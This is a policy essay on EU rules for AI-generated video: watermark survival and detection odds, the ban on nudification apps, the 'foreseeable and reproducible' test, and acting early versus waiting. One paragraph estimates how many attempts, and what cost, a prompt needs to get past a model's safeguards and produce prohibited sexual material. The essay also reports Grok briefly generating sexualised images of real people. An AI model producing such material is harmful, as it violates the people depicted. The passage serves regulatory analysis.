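There is no agreed way to measure these survival rates. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the code sets out how to comply before common evaluation standards exist, so providers will at first rely on their own tests. These have the same weakness as the developers' own preference tests, because the company chooses the clips and the distortions. A useful test would measure how often a detector finds the mark after a clip has gone through each large platform, and how often it reports a mark in a clip that has none.

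Checking is also inconvenient if every company has its own watermark. Google's SynthID is becoming less of a private system. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI among Google's partners on it. The code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making different marks work together, according to the National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*. The same article notes that the drafters made forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in a clip without any mark, optional because they didn't consider it mature enough.

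Open models are the largest gap in watermarking. If the developer adds the watermark after generating a clip, someone who runs the model on their own computer can skip that step. Building the watermark into the generation itself makes it harder to avoid, but a person with the weights can train the model further, and the watermark may not survive that.

What a missing mark tells us can be calculated. Suppose half of the clips that a newsroom receives as suspicious are AI-made, 80% of those come from tools that add marks, and the marks survive in half of those clips. The newsroom will find a mark in 40% of the AI clips. Among clips without a mark,

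P(AI-made | no mark) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

The missing mark lowers the probability that the clip is AI-generated only from 50% to 37.5%, so an editor who treats unmarked clips as real will often be wrong. A mark is much stronger evidence, as long as forgeries are rare. Marking is therefore a good way to recognise AI videos only when their makers don't mind being recognised.

### A ban that includes a test of foresight

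The EU decided that labels were not enough for sexual deepfakes. An international outcry arose early in 2026 over the chatbot Grok, which had briefly let users of the platform X make sexualised images of real people. In response, lawmakers added a ban to an amending law already under discussion, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July. Since 2 December, nobody may sell or use in the EU an AI system that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

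Applying the ban to an app that advertises undressing people requires no forecast, because the app's purpose is obvious. General video models are harder to judge. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the ban also covers systems for which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A developer therefore has to foresee some of what its users will do.

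"Foreseeable" is the easier condition to judge. After Grok, no provider of a tool that edits pictures of people can claim not to have thought of such misuse. "Reproducible" is harder because the same prompt produces a given output only some of the time. If a prompt gets past the safeguards in 10% of attempts, a user who makes 29 clips has a 95% chance of at least one success. At Google's November price for eight-second clips, that would cost about $16. If the prompt works in 0.1% of attempts, the same chance takes about 3,000 clips and almost $1,700. Most people would call the first outcome reproducible and hesitate over the second, but a determined abuser can afford both, and an open model makes the attempts much cheaper.

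The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. It would help developers if the final version specified a number of attempts, or at least required them to report a success rate with the best prompts their testers could find. A statement that the system "normally refuses" wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

Enforcement has started slowly. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable on the first day of the ban, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which cites Politico. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) gives the same figure. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed an authority to enforce the AI Act fifteen months after the deadline, and eleven other countries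 had made only temporary appointments.

A count from the first day can't show that the ban has failed. A website operator outside the EU may ignore the law until a payment company or search engine drops the site. The Commission seems to expect this, because it immediately asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Repeating the count in six months would be a much better test, provided it also included new sites that had replaced the old ones.

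### Acting early or waiting

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

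A simple comparison shows when a poor forecast matters. A rule is worth its cost if

p · r · H > c

where p is the probability of the harm without the rule, H its size, r the share of it that the rule would prevent, and c the cost of the rule. Suppose a rule costs €2 million and would prevent half of a harm worth €100 million. It pays off if the probability of the harm is above 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. If one forecaster says 10% and another 60%, they disagree greatly about the future and should still agree on the rule. If their estimates are 1% and 20%, the decision depends on who is right, and better evidence is worth paying for.

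The harm from sexual deepfakes is already happening, so p is not in doubt, and waiting for better forecasts of video quality would not change the decision. The uncertain number is r, and the nine websites that stayed online suggest it may be small at first. Marking is similar, because fake clips are certain to circulate but it is unclear how many marks will survive. Lawmakers who write rules about outputs don't need to predict models, but they still have to predict how well the rules will work, and they have not clearly been better at that.

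One argument for acting early is that legislation takes a long time. About eleven months passed between the outcry over Grok and the first day of the ban, which was fast for the EU. Over roughly the same period, ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 and Seedance 2.5. A government that waits for complete evidence before it starts writing a rule will therefore apply it to the next generation of models or the one after that.

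Their opponents answer that an early rule may regulate the wrong thing. In February 2024, after OpenAI's preview, a legislator might reasonably have written a rule for clips of a minute or longer. That rule would not have covered a 30-second clip from the leading products of late 2026, and it might have left out sound, which makes a fake politician far more convincing. Companies would also have spent money on compliance, and some would then have had a reason to keep the rule.

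This is a good argument against writing specifications into law, but a much weaker one against acting. For example, a duty to mark every AI-generated clip applies to clips of any length, with or without sound. Lawmakers can also write rules that are easier to correct later. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technological change makes it necessary, and the marking code lets companies replace the two layers with another technique if they can show that it works at least as well. Such clauses help only if somebody measures the results, so the lack of common tests for watermarks is a more serious problem than the choice of any particular watermark.

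Waiting makes most sense when the harm depends on an ability that nobody has measured and the rule would be expensive. For example, video that a model generates live might let a fraudster impersonate a relative or a company director in a call. Requiring identity checks for every video tool would burden millions of harmless users, and the probability of large losses is hard to estimate. While it waits, a government can pay for a test with fixed prompts and real viewers, and decide in advance what result would bring the rule into force. Developers of open models should run such a test before they publish the weights, because they can't recall them afterwards.
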